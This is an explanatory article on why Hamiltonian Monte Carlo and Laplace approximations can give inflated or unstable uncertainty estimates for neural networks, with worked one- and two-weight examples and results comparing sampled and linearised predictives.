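# Why Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Laplace approximations can give large and unstable uncertainty estimates for neural networks

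## What do Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation compute?

A neural network is a function f(x, w) that turns an input x into an output using a long list of adjustable numbers w, called the weights. Ordinary training finds one setting of the weights that fits the data. A Bayesian neural network considers every setting, counting each in proportion to how plausible it is given the data and some prior assumptions, and measures uncertainty by the spread of the resulting predictions. The spread is larger where plausible networks disagree, often on inputs far from the training data.

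Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a network of useful size. The Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) approximate it, and both have been used on neural networks since the 1990s. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992), MacKay put error bars on a network's weights and outputs by fitting a Gaussian to the plausible weights. Neal's *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method* then showed that a simulation technique from physics could approximate the true predictions as closely as one likes, without assuming that the plausible weights follow a Gaussian. His thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1995), found that this technique, now called HMC, worked better than random-walk samplers.

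Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation can both return variances that are far too large, or that change with settings that have no effect on the trained function. Both also give correct answers in some cases, and what they compute is easiest to see in these cases.

### From weights to predictive variance

The prior, p(w), is a probability distribution over the weights before any data come in. The default choice gives each weight an independent Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/α. The number α is the prior precision, and a small α means that large weights count as plausible. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the observed data D if the weights were w. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales:

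p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over weights after combining prior and data. The denominator is an integral over all weight settings, with one dimension per weight, and nobody can evaluate it for a large network. Neither method requires it. The Laplace approximation needs only the shape of the numerator near a peak, and HMC needs only the numerator's gradient and the ratio of its values at pairs of points.

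A prediction averages over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) calls this the Bayesian model average. In practice, researchers draw a finite number of weight settings, run the network with each and average the results.

Suppose now that every observation is the network's output plus random noise of variance σ². The variance of a new observation at x then splits into two parts:

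Var(y | x, D) = σ² + Var[f(x, w)], with w drawn from the posterior

The noise term is data uncertainty, also called aleatoric. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler: each reading differs a little from the last, and taking more readings does nothing to make the ruler less noisy. The other term is uncertainty about the weights, which is a form of model or epistemic uncertainty, and more data do shrink it. "Predictive variance" will mean this term alone, without the noise. (Usage varies; Valdenegro-Toro uses "predictive uncertainty" for the sum.)

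Uncertainty from choosing the wrong form of model falls outside both terms. Valdenegro-Toro also counts this as epistemic uncertainty, but the spread over weights misses most of it. If a straight line is fitted to a curve with enough data, the posterior over slopes becomes very narrow, even though none of those lines matches the curve.

A neural network's posterior can be described in weight space, as a distribution over weight settings, or in function space, as a distribution over predictions. Because many different weight settings can give the same function, a posterior can be very wide in weight space but narrow in function space. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation both approximate the posterior in weight space, but predictive variance measures its spread in function space.

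### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that matches it at one peak. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train the network to the weight setting ŵ with the highest posterior density, the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. With a Gaussian prior, the negative log prior is (α/2)‖w‖² plus a constant, so this is ordinary training with weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights.
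2. Compute the curvature of the loss at ŵ, where the loss is the negative log of likelihood times prior. The exact curvature is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives.
3. Invert the curvature matrix to get a covariance matrix Σ. Sharp curvature in some direction means that the data pin the weights down there, so the variance is small. Weak curvature gives a large variance.
4. Turn the Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance Σ into a spread of predictions.

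A Taylor expansion of the loss around the MAP estimate justifies the steps. The slope there is zero, so the first term after the constant is quadratic. The Laplace approximation drops all higher-order terms, and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian. The approximation is therefore Gaussian whatever the shape of the true posterior. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) describes the result as a pragmatic estimate around one trained solution and notes that the full posterior may have several peaks and not be Gaussian.

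Step 2 almost never uses the true Hessian. For each data point the Hessian of the loss contains two pieces. One is a product of first derivatives of the network. The other multiplies the residual, meaning the gap between data and prediction, by the network's second derivatives. The generalized Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) keeps the product of first derivatives and drops the rest. Write J(x) for the row of derivatives of f(x, w) with respect to each weight, taken at ŵ. For a network with one output and Gaussian noise, the GGN is the sum of J(xₙ)ᵀJ(xₙ)/σ² over the training points xₙ. With the prior added, the covariance is

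Σ = (GGN + αI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. This is the form that Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, build into their software.

The GGN replaces the Hessian for two reasons. First, the network's second derivatives take too much computation. Second, training rarely stops exactly on a peak, so the Hessian can have negative curvature in some directions, and inverting it there would give a meaningless negative variance. The GGN never has negative curvature. Adding αI raises the curvature in every direction to at least α, so no direction in weight space can have a variance above 1/α, the variance of the prior, but a wide prior still allows large variances.

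Dropping the residual term has no effect if the residuals are all zero or if the network is linear in its weights. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, point out that zero residuals would mean the network had fitted the noise, which is undesirable. They instead interpret using the GGN as replacing the network with its first-order expansion around ŵ, which is linear in the weights.

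That reading matters for step 4, where there are two ways to predict. The sampled predictive draws weights from the Gaussian and runs the original network:

V_sampled(x) = Var[f(x, w)], with w drawn from N(ŵ, Σ)

The linearised predictive uses the same Gaussian but puts f(x, ŵ) + J(x)(w − ŵ) in place of the network, and the variance then comes out in closed form:

V_linearised(x) = J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ

The two versions agree exactly if the network is linear in its weights. Otherwise they can differ greatly, and the sampled version is the one known to fail severely.

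A ResNet-18, a modest image classifier, has about 11.2 million weights, so its full covariance matrix would have about 125 trillion entries. Practical versions of the Laplace approximation therefore add further approximations to the Gaussian one. They keep only the diagonal, one block for each layer, or a few dominant directions of the matrix, or they treat only the last layer as uncertain.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

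HMC produces a long sequence of weight settings, called a chain, without fitting a particular shape to the posterior. In the long run, the fraction of the chain in each region of weight space matches that region's posterior probability. The predictive variance is the variance of the network's outputs over the chain.

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies* (Mukherjee and Vats, 2026) explains the mechanism with a ball in a frictionless bowl. The height of the bowl at w is the potential energy U(w) = −log[p(D | w) p(w)], the same loss as before, so plausible weights lie near the bottom. Someone pushes the ball in a random direction, lets it roll for a while and records its position. One iteration goes as follows.

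1. Draw a momentum r, one number for each weight, from a standard Gaussian.
2. Simulate the motion with L leapfrog steps of size ε. Each step updates the momentum halfway, r ← r − (ε/2)∇U(w), then moves the weights, w ← w + εr, then completes the momentum update with the slope at the new position, r ← r − (ε/2)∇U(w).
3. Compare the total energy H = U(w) + ½‖r‖² at the start and the end. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)). After a rejection, record the old weights a second time.

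The random push lets the chain reach the tails of the posterior. Total energy stays almost constant while the ball rolls, so without fresh momentum it could never rise above its initial energy. The accept-or-reject step corrects the error that comes from moving in finite jumps. Exact motion would leave H unchanged and every proposal would be accepted, but finite jumps make H drift, and large jumps make it drift badly. On a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, with the total simulated time held at 10, Mukherjee and Vats measured acceptance rates of 99.95% at ε = 0.1, 92% at ε = 1 and 0.4% at ε = 10.

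Neal's review *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2012) compares leapfrog steps with the more obvious Euler method, which updates position and momentum together from their old values. On a simple bowl where the true path is a circle, Euler's path spirals outwards without limit, while the leapfrog path at the same step size is indistinguishable from the circle. Leapfrog steps are also reversible and preserve volume, and the proof that HMC is correct depends on both properties.

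That proof shows that if the current weights are a draw from the posterior, the next ones are too. A chain that starts elsewhere approaches the posterior as the number of iterations goes to infinity, barring special cases such as a trajectory that always returns to its starting point. The theorem gives no guarantee for a finite run, so users discard the early samples, called the "burn-in", and need convergence statistics to judge whether the remaining samples are good enough.

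Long HMC runs take a lot of computation because every leapfrog step needs a gradient over the whole training set. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on image and text classifiers by spreading the work over 512 specialised processors, and report that a single sample can require tens of thousands of passes through the data. Minibatch samplers instead compute each gradient on part of the data, and they usually leave out the accept-or-reject step. Izmailov and colleagues call such methods fundamentally biased. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), who argue in *Position* that sampling is the future of the field, reply that bad starting points and too few samples usually do more damage than the step-size error that the accept-or-reject step would remove. They also report that sampling now takes roughly as long as the training that precedes it.

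Researchers nonetheless often judge other methods against HMC. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), for instance, uses it as a "gold standard" for evaluating methods that need less computation. The theorem supports this use if the chain has run long enough, which researchers have to check.

### One weight: both methods are right

Take the smallest possible network, f(x) = w·x, with a single weight. Give it 100 observations, all at x = 1, with mean 1 and noise variance 1, and set the prior precision to α = 0.1. Up to a constant the loss is

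U(w) = 50(w − 1)² + 0.05w²

This is exactly quadratic, so the posterior is exactly Gaussian. The 100 observations contribute 100 to its precision and the prior contributes 0.1, so its variance is 1/100.1, or about 0.01. Its mean is 100/100.1, or about 0.999. At x = 1, a new observation has a total variance of about 1.01, nearly all of it from noise.

The Laplace approximation reproduces this exactly. The derivative of f with respect to w at x = 1 is 1, so the GGN is 100 and Σ = 1/(100 + 0.1). The log posterior has no terms beyond the quadratic for the approximation to drop, and the sampled and linearised predictives are the same because f is linear in w.

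HMC reaches the same variance by simulating motion. A leapfrog step from w = 1.1 with momentum 0.5 and step size ε = 0.05 moves the weight to about 1.112, and the momentum falls to about −0.036 as the potential energy rises. The total energy rises from 0.6855 to 0.6938, so the acceptance probability is exp(−0.0083), about 99%. Under exact motion, the weight would oscillate around 0.999 with a period of 2π/√100.1, or 0.628 time units. After a quarter of a period, its displacement from the centre would be r/√100.1, where r is the initial momentum. Since r has variance 1, the new weight would have variance 1/100.1, and it would be independent of the old one.

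### Two weights, same functions

We can now write the slope as a product of two weights, f(x) = w₁·w₂·x, and keep the data, the noise and the prior precision for each weight the same. This two-weight network represents the same functions as before, all straight lines through the origin, but now many pairs of weights give the same line. For example, a slope of 1 comes from (1, 1), (2, ½), (−1, −1) and every other point on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1.

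The model's true predictive variance at x = 1 is still about 0.01. The likelihood depends on the weights only through their product z = w₁w₂ and is proportional to exp(−50(z − 1)²). The two Gaussian priors on the weights imply a prior on z with density proportional to K₀(|z|/10), where K₀ is a modified Bessel function. This prior falls by only about a fifth between z = 0.7 and z = 1.3, while the likelihood falls by a factor of 90 from z = 1 to either end of that range. The likelihood therefore almost entirely determines the posterior of z, which has variance 0.0100.

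Each weight has a posterior variance of about 4, some 400 times that of the product w₁w₂, because the posterior stretches far along the hyperbola. At the point (1, 1), raising w₁ by a small amount t and lowering w₂ by the same amount changes the product from 1 to (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t², a difference of only t². A direction like this, along which the training predictions do not change to first order, is called a flat direction. Real networks have many flat directions. Izmailov and colleagues found that in large networks the prior tends to set the scale of the posterior over the weights, as we would expect if the data barely constrain most directions.

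### Three meanings of a large or unstable variance

People who complain that a Bayesian variance is "too large" or "unstable" may have any of three situations in mind.

The posterior may really be wide. In the one-weight network, the predictive variance at input x is x²/100.1, so at x = 100 it is about 100, ten thousand times its value at the training data. This variance is computed correctly and is large because a small error in the slope causes a large prediction error far from the data. A better sampler would give the same result, so reducing the variance would require changing the model, the prior or the amount of data.

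The Laplace approximation can also be wider than the posterior. Immer and colleagues show this in a classifier with two parameters, where the Laplace Gaussian extends into regions that contain none of 100,000 HMC samples. Repeating the calculation won't reveal this error, because it gives the same wrong Gaussian each time. The Gaussian can also change with how the network is parameterized, and *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) links the instability of Laplace approximations to this dependence.

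Finally, the uncertainty estimate can vary from run to run even though the posterior is fixed. Ten independent draws from the one-weight posterior estimate its variance of 0.01 with a standard error of about 0.005; a thousand draws reduce the standard error to about 0.0004. Draws within a chain are usually correlated, which increases the error. Sommer and Rügamer distinguish this Monte Carlo error from initialisation error, which comes from where a chain starts, and from discretisation error, which comes from the step size. Poor settings alone can also produce a bad estimate. If HMC runs on the one-weight network with small steps and trajectories of 0.628 time units, each trajectory completes a full period and ends almost where it began. Nearly every proposal is accepted, but a short run gives a variance estimate close to zero.

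Changing the prior precision α changes the posterior itself, so the variance should change too. In practice, it is harder to separate changes to the posterior from changes to its approximation, because users often choose α after training by whichever criterion their software offers. Weber and colleagues compared four ways of choosing α on a small regression task, two of which also tuned the noise variance. They fitted a noisy sine wave using the full curvature matrix and the linearised predictive. The average negative log-likelihood, a penalty for poor predictions where lower is better, ranged from 0.51 to 1.44.

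## Why does the Laplace approximation often give variances that are far too large?

Networks drawn from a Laplace approximation often fit even the training data poorly, although the Gaussian is centred on weights that fit the data well and takes its width from the curvature there. Immer and colleagues trace the observation of this underfitting to Neil Lawrence's Cambridge thesis, *Variational Inference in Probabilistic Models* (2001). Roy, Miani and colleagues point out in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) that people rarely see it outside neural networks. Unlike most statistical models, neural networks have far more weights than the data can determine, and the excess variance comes mainly from the directions in weight space that the data do not determine.

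### Directions without data

Each observation adds the matrix J(xₙ)ᵀJ(xₙ)/σ² to the GGN, and this matrix has curvature only along the direction J(xₙ). With a hundred observations and a thousand weights, the GGN is therefore exactly zero along at least nine hundred directions. In a classifier with ten outputs, each image can add curvature along up to ten directions. CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, can therefore give curvature to at most 500,000 directions. The ResNet-18 has 11.2 million weights, so more than 95% of its directions are flat.

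Roy and colleagues split the Laplace covariance accordingly:

Σ = U₁(Λ + αI)⁻¹U₁ᵀ + (1/α)U₂U₂ᵀ

The columns of U₁ are the directions with non-zero curvature, Λ holds those curvatures, and the columns of U₂ are the flat directions. The first part depends on both the data and the prior, and its variance falls as observations accumulate. The second part depends only on the prior, so the Gaussian keeps the full prior variance 1/α along every flat direction.

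This also happens when the curvature is small but not zero. A direction with curvature λ has variance 1/(λ + α), which is close to 1/α whenever λ is much smaller than α.

Keeping the prior variance in a flat direction is correct for a model that is linear in its weights. If a direction has no effect on any training prediction, the data carry no information about it, and Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged along it. But a neural network's flat directions are flat only to first order, and a step of the size the prior allows can change the predictions completely.

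To see how much, take a sample that differs from the MAP estimate only in the flat directions, w = ŵ + U₂z, where each entry of z has variance 1/α. Expanding the output at a training input x to second order gives

f(x, ŵ + U₂z) ≈ f(x, ŵ) + J(x)U₂z + ½zᵀAz

where A is the matrix of second derivatives of the network's output, restricted to the flat directions. The middle term is zero because the directions are flat. The last term is not, and for Gaussian z its mean and variance have simple forms:

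mean = tr(A)/(2α)

variance = tr(A²)/(2α²)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Since tr(A²) equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of A, upward and downward curvature can cancel in the mean but not in the variance.

The excess variance grows with the square of the prior variance, so a prior with ten times the variance gives a hundred times the excess. It also grows with the number of directions in which the loss is flat, because each one along which the network's output curves adds a positive amount. The formula does not include the number of observations, and more data help only if they make the loss curve in directions where it was flat. In an ordinary model with few parameters, the loss curvature in every direction grows in proportion to the number of observations N. The weights' variance then falls like 1/N and the variance of the second-order error like 1/N²,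 so the Laplace approximation works well.

In a deep network, third-order and higher terms also matter for steps this long, so the formula explains where the excess variance comes from but does not predict its size.

### The two-weight network again

For f(x) = w₁·w₂·x, the second-order calculation is exact because a product of two weights has no higher-order terms. With 100 observations at x = 1 and α = 0.1, the MAP estimate is w₁ = w₂ = 0.9995 or w₁ = w₂ = −0.9995. We can safely round the positive solution to (1, 1) for now. The derivatives of the output at x = 1 are then J = (1, 1), and every entry of the 2 × 2 GGN is 100.

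This matrix has curvature 200 along the direction (1, 1)/√2, in which the two weights increase together, and zero curvature along (1, −1)/√2, in which one increases as the other decreases. After adding α, the variance is 1/200.1, or about 0.005, in the first direction and 1/0.1 = 10 in the second.

A step of length t in the flat direction moves each weight by t/√2, so the output becomes

(1 + t/√2)(1 − t/√2) = 1 − t²/2

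Since t has variance 10, the average of t² is 10, and the mean output is 1 − 5 = −4. The variance of t²/2 is 50, which agrees with the general formula for A = −1 and α = 0.1. The true predictive variance is 0.01, so the sampled predictive variance is about five thousand times too large. About two-thirds of the sampled networks also slope downwards, although the data leave almost no doubt that the slope is close to 1.

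The linearised predictive replaces the product w₁w₂ with w₁ + w₂ − 1. A step in the flat direction adds to one weight what it subtracts from the other, so it leaves this sum unchanged. Only the curved direction contributes variance, giving the correct value of 2/200.1, or about 0.01.

The exact Hessian includes the residual term that the GGN omits, but it gives only somewhat better results. At the exact MAP estimate, the prior reduces the slope to 0.999, which leaves an average residual of 0.001 over the 100 observations. The residual term therefore adds 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 to the curvature in the flat direction. This equals α because the gradients of the data and prior terms cancel at the MAP estimate. The precision in the flat direction is then 2α, the variance is 5, and the sampled predictive has mean −1.5 and variance 12.5.

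| Method | Variance of each weight | Mean output at x = 1 | Predictive variance at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True posterior | about 4 | about 1 | 0.01 |
| GGN, sampled | 5 | −4 | 50 |
| Exact Hessian, sampled | 2.5 | −1.5 | 12.5 |
| GGN, linearised | 5 | 1 | 0.01 |

The Gaussian overstates the predictive variance mainly because it has the wrong shape. The posterior curves along the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, but the Gaussian extends straight along the tangent. Its width is a smaller problem. With the GGN, each weight has a variance of 5, not far from the true 4 (which counts both branches of the hyperbola). With the exact Hessian, the Gaussian is narrower in each weight than the true posterior but still overstates the predictive variance more than a thousandfold.

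More data would widen the gap. With a million observations at x = 1 instead of a hundred, the true predictive variance would fall to about one millionth, but the two sampled variances would stay at about 50 and 12.5 because observations of the product add no curvature in the flat direction.

### Comparing the two predictives on the same Gaussian

Immer and colleagues gave the first evidence that much of the problem comes from combining this Gaussian with the original network. Their smallest example is the two-parameter classifier in which the Laplace Gaussian extends beyond the HMC samples. The output is 5·tanh(wx + b), which a sigmoid converts into the probability of class 1. The inputs are −6, −4, −2, 2, 4 and 6, with the negative ones in class 0 and the positive ones in class 1. Both w and b have a standard Gaussian prior.

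Only a positive slope w fits these data, so the HMC samples lie at w > 0, in a skewed distribution with a long tail towards steep slopes. The Laplace Gaussian, however, must be symmetric about its peak. With the settings above, its mean for w works out to about 0.41 and its standard deviation to about 0.57, so roughly a quarter of its samples have a negative slope. Those networks misclassify the training points, and do so confidently because tanh saturates. At x = 3, the sampled Laplace predictive therefore has one peak near probability 1 and another near 0, while the HMC and linearised predictives have only the peak near 1.

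Immer and colleagues repeated the test with the exact Hessian, which gives a narrower Gaussian than the GGN, and the sampled predictive still underfitted. The linearised predictive came closest to HMC even though it used the widest Gaussian they tried.

No direction in this example is strictly flat. There are six observations for two weights, and the data reduce the variance of w from 1 under the prior to about a third. The Gaussian still covers weights where the network behaves quite differently than it does at the MAP estimate. This problem is most extreme in flat directions, where only the prior limits the Gaussian's width.

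In a second example, Immer and colleagues trained networks of different depths on 265 points from a two-dimensional dataset with two banana-shaped classes. Their main network had two hidden layers of 50 units and about 2,750 weights, so at least 2,400 directions were exactly flat. Its sampled predictive had a washed-out mean and very large variance everywhere. With three hidden layers (about 5,300 weights), the sampled predictive failed completely. With one hidden layer, the network had only about 200 weights, fewer than the number of data points, and the sampled predictive improved slightly but still greatly overestimated the variance. This trend fits the flat-direction account, and the smallest network's failure shows that weakly curved directions can be enough to inflate the variance. However, depth also makes a network more non-linear in its weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate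 the effect of flat directions.

The larger experiments used image classifiers and small tabular datasets from UCI, a public machine-learning repository. Both predictives used the same form of Gaussian, with the full GGN on the UCI tasks and a version with one block per layer on the images. The researchers chose α separately for each predictive on validation data, so the sampled one was tested with the α that suited it best. Lower negative log-likelihood is better.

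| Task | Accuracy: MAP | Sampled | Linearised | Negative log-likelihood: MAP | Sampled | Linearised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine convolutional blocks | 80.92% | 21.74% | 81.37% | 0.605 | 2.114 | 0.601 |
| CIFAR-10, six layers | 77.41% | 72.49% | 77.44% | 0.680 | 1.274 | 0.679 |
| Glass types | 68.4% | 45.9% | 67.8% | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.86 |
| Vehicle silhouettes | 82.7% | 71.2% | 82.8% | 0.420 | 0.885 | 0.428 |
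| Handwritten digits | 97.4% | 92.4% | 96.4% | 0.094 | 0.875 | 0.250 |
| Waveforms | 85.5% | 85.8% | 85.4% | 0.335 | 0.516 | 0.339 |

In the first row, which is the well-known result, sampling from the Gaussian reduced the network's accuracy from four in five images to about one in five. The resulting negative log-likelihood of 2.114 is barely better than the 2.303 from giving all ten classes equal probability. Changing only the predictive restored the accuracy. A separate sweep over α gives an even cleaner comparison because both predictives used the same α, and the linearised predictive did better at every value.

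The collapse is far from universal, though. The six-layer network lost only five percentage points on the same images, and on the waveform data the sampled predictive was as accurate as the others but less confident. Its calibration error there, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.233, against 0.041 for the MAP estimate and 0.049 for the linearised predictive. A user who checks only accuracy could therefore miss the problem.

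Linearising also does not always beat having no weight uncertainty. On the digits, the linearised predictive was much better than the sampled one, but the plain MAP network had by far the lowest negative log-likelihood of the three.

Large variances could still be useful if they were largest on unfamiliar inputs. Immer and colleagues measured how well each method's uncertainty separates CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN, a set of house-number images not used in training. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the nine-block network scored 0.792 with the MAP estimate, 0.689 with the sampled predictive and 0.843 with the linearised one. When every prediction is uncertain, uncertainty does little to distinguish one image from another. But on another task, a classifier of clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) detected handwritten digits better with the sampled predictive (0.945) than with the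 MAP estimate (0.864), even though sampling lowered its accuracy by seven points.

### Testing the flat-direction account

The comparison of predictives shows that linearising helps, but it does not show that flat directions cause the excess uncertainty. Roy and colleagues tested this more directly. They fitted a sine curve with a network of two hidden layers of ten units, which is small enough for exact calculation. They split each weight sample into its flat and curved parts and ran the original network with each part alone. The excess uncertainty near the training data came from the flat part. A small classifier of two overlapping clusters gave the same result.

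They also varied the number of flat directions, using a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They kept its weights fixed and rebuilt the GGN from different-sized subsets of the training images. A smaller subset gives a GGN of lower rank, so fewer directions have curvature and more keep the prior variance. The sampled networks' training accuracy rose with the rank.

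The rank experiment is confounded because each added image not only changes the rank but also increases the curvature in directions that already had some, which narrows the Gaussian there too. The experiment on the sine curve avoids this problem by separating the two parts of a single Gaussian. Together, the experiments are good evidence that the flat part causes most of the excess variance, at least in small networks.

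The evidence is less clear for larger networks. On a 44,000-weight network for MNIST, using the same α for both predictives, Roy and colleagues measured 14.6% accuracy for the sampled predictive and 92.6% for the linearised one. With ten outputs each, 60,000 images could in principle give curvature to all 44,000 directions, so counting alone does not guarantee that any direction is flat. In practice a few large curvatures dominate the GGN, so they computed at most 2,000 curved directions and gave the rest the full prior variance. If some of the omitted curvatures were not small compared with α, this approximation made the sampled predictive look worse than an exact calculation would.

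The MNIST result also shows that excess variance does not necessarily make predictions cautious. The sampled predictive distribution had an average confidence of 59%, but its negative log-likelihood was 3.81, worse than the 2.303 from assigning equal probability to all ten digits. A systematic shift in the predictions would explain this. The second-order term has a mean as well as a variance. In the two-weight network, that mean moves the average prediction from 1 to −4, and averaging over more samples cannot remove the shift.

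### Why an extra approximation helps

Linearising the network helps with the severe underfitting, even though it adds a second approximation. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) credits Foong and colleagues (2019) with proposing the linearised predictive as a remedy. Researchers have since offered two explanations for why it works.

The first is consistency. *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (Immer, 2020) interprets the GGN as a linear model of the network. Immer and colleagues argue that if the Gaussian describes uncertainty about the weights of that linear model, predictions should come from the linear model too. For regression with Gaussian noise, a Gaussian with the GGN covariance is exactly the posterior of the linearised network. The sampled predictive instead uses weights drawn from that Gaussian in the original,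 nonlinear network.

In the two-weight example, the linear model is w₁ + w₂ − 1. Given data on that sum, a variance of 10 along (1, −1) is correct, because the sum does not determine the difference between the weights. The error arises only when the product w₁w₂ replaces the sum.

The second explanation, from Roy and colleagues, concerns reparameterisation: moving from one weight setting to another that gives the same function. For a linear model, all the settings that share the same training predictions form a straight, flat surface, and a Gaussian can spread along it without changing any of them. For a neural network the corresponding surface is usually curved, like the hyperbola, and a straight Gaussian leaves it. Linearising straightens the surface, so the flat part of a sample again has no effect on the training predictions. The linearised predictive is therefore invariant to small reparameterisations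 around the MAP estimate. (The Gaussian itself still depends on which of the equivalent settings training happened to find.)

These explanations are compatible, and in the two-weight network they describe the same calculation, but their predictions differ elsewhere. Inconsistency with the GGN cannot be the whole cause, because the problem remains with the exact Hessian, which is computed without a linear model. The two-weight network still has a predictive variance of 12.5, and the tanh classifier still underfits. Consistency is not strictly necessary either. Roy and colleagues built a sampler that takes many small steps, recomputes the GGN at each one and moves only in directions that have curvature there. With this sampler, the original, non-linearised MNIST network reached 98.7% accuracy.

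Reparameterisation doesn't explain every case. In the tanh classifier, any small change to the two weights alters at least one of the six training predictions, yet linearising still helps. Immer and colleagues offer a simpler explanation that covers this case. A linear model extends the behaviour at the MAP estimate smoothly to distant weights, where the original network can do almost anything. The geometry of reparameterisation still explains why the failure is so severe in large networks, and the linear model is the natural partner for the GGN Gaussian because the two are consistent with each other.

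There is also a simple bound that holds whichever explanation one prefers. In regression, the linearised variance at a training input is always below the noise variance σ². A single observation at x would on its own reduce it to

σ²‖J(x)‖² / (‖J(x)‖² + ασ²)

which is less than σ² for every positive α, and further observations can only lower it. The sampled predictive has no such ceiling.

The bound applies only at the training inputs. At a new input x, a direction that was flat for the training data may well change the prediction, and the linearised variance then gains the term ‖J(x)U₂‖²/α. This term is useful because it makes the uncertainty grow away from the data, as Immer and colleagues saw on the banana-shaped classes. Deleting the flat directions would remove the underfitting, but it would also remove this term.

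Raising α has a similar drawback. A strong enough prior will suppress the excess variance of the sampled predictive, which falls as 1/α², but it also shrinks the useful term at new inputs, which falls as 1/α. Roy and colleagues needed a large prior precision to get meaningful samples on CIFAR-10, where the sampled predictive then reached 71.7% accuracy, against 86.3% for the linearised one. They note that a high precision also shrinks the predictive uncertainty almost to zero. Retraining the two-weight network with α = 10 instead of 0.1 reduces the excess variance from 50 to 0.005, but the stronger prior also pulls the fitted slope down from 0.999 to 0.9.

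## Why does the Laplace variance change when the trained function does not?

The sampled variance of about 50 in the two-weight example depends on which weights training reached. The weights w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 give the same line as (1, 1), but if we centre the Laplace Gaussian on them and keep the same data and α = 0.1, the sampled variance at x = 1 falls to about 0.03.

### Rescaled weights

At (10, 0.1) the derivatives of the output are J = (0.1, 10). The GGN has curvature 10,001 along J and none at right angles to it, so the variance in the flat direction is still 10. But the flat direction now runs almost parallel to the w₁ axis. A step of length t adds about t to w₁ and takes only about 0.01t from w₂, and the output becomes

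(10 + t)(0.1 − 0.01t) = 1 − 0.01t²

The same step changes the output by 0.01t² here, a fiftieth of the t²/2 change at the balanced solution (1, 1). This change has a variance of 0.02, the curved direction adds 0.01, and an interaction between the two adds 0.001. The mean output is 0.9, compared with −4 at the balanced solution. The hyperbola is nearly straight this far out, so a Gaussian stretched along a straight line stays close to it.

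The linearised variance is 100.01/10,001.1, which is still 0.01. The true predictive variance is also 0.01, since the posterior does not depend on where an optimiser stopped.

The prior favors the balanced solution. Its penalty is 0.1 at (1, 1) and 5.0 at (10, 0.1), so the posterior density is about 130 times higher at (1, 1). Training with weight decay will end there if it runs to convergence, but this may take a long time. Without weight decay, gradient descent in small steps leaves w₁² − w₂² unchanged, so a network that starts unbalanced stays unbalanced. With α = 0.1 the imbalance decays, but near (10, 0.1) the error in the slope shrinks about fifty thousand times faster than the imbalance. If training stops when the predictions stop improving, it will stop long before the weights balance.

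The same freedom exists in ordinary networks. Roy and colleagues give the example w₁·ReLU(w₂x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Dividing w₁ by a positive constant and multiplying w₂ by the same constant does not change the function. This rescaling changes the GGN in a way that exactly compensates for the weights' new scale, but it does not change the prior term αI.

For the linearised predictive, multiplying a weight by k in a way that preserves the function has the same effect as leaving the weight alone and multiplying its prior precision by k². Moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) is therefore equivalent to replacing the two prior precisions of 0.1 by 10 and 0.001. This barely changes the variance at x = 1, where a hundred observations outweigh the prior, but it can change the variance a great deal at inputs where most of it comes from the prior. Linearising therefore makes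 the variance much less sensitive to rescaling near the data than elsewhere.

### A prior precision chosen after training

Weight decay already sets a value of α, but users of the Laplace approximation commonly choose a different one after training. The new value changes the covariance Σ but not the trained weights, so the trained function stays the same.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, worked out the consequences for classifiers with two classes. If the network's output is f and its linearised variance is v, the confidence in the preferred class is approximately

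sigmoid(|f| / √(1 + πv/8))

A larger variance pulls the confidence towards 50% but does not change the predicted class. For f = 4, the confidence is 98% when v = 0, 65% when v = 100 and 55% when v = 1,000. If v comes almost entirely from flat directions, dividing α by ten is enough to raise it from 100 to 1,000.

The prior precision matters even more far from the data. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so along a ray leading away from the data its output eventually grows in proportion to the distance, and an ordinary classifier's confidence approaches 1. With a Laplace approximation, the linearised standard deviation also grows in proportion to the distance, and the confidence settles at a limit below 1. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a larger prior variance lowers the confidence at every input, down to some limit, and that a prior variance near zero restores the ordinary classifier's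 overconfidence.

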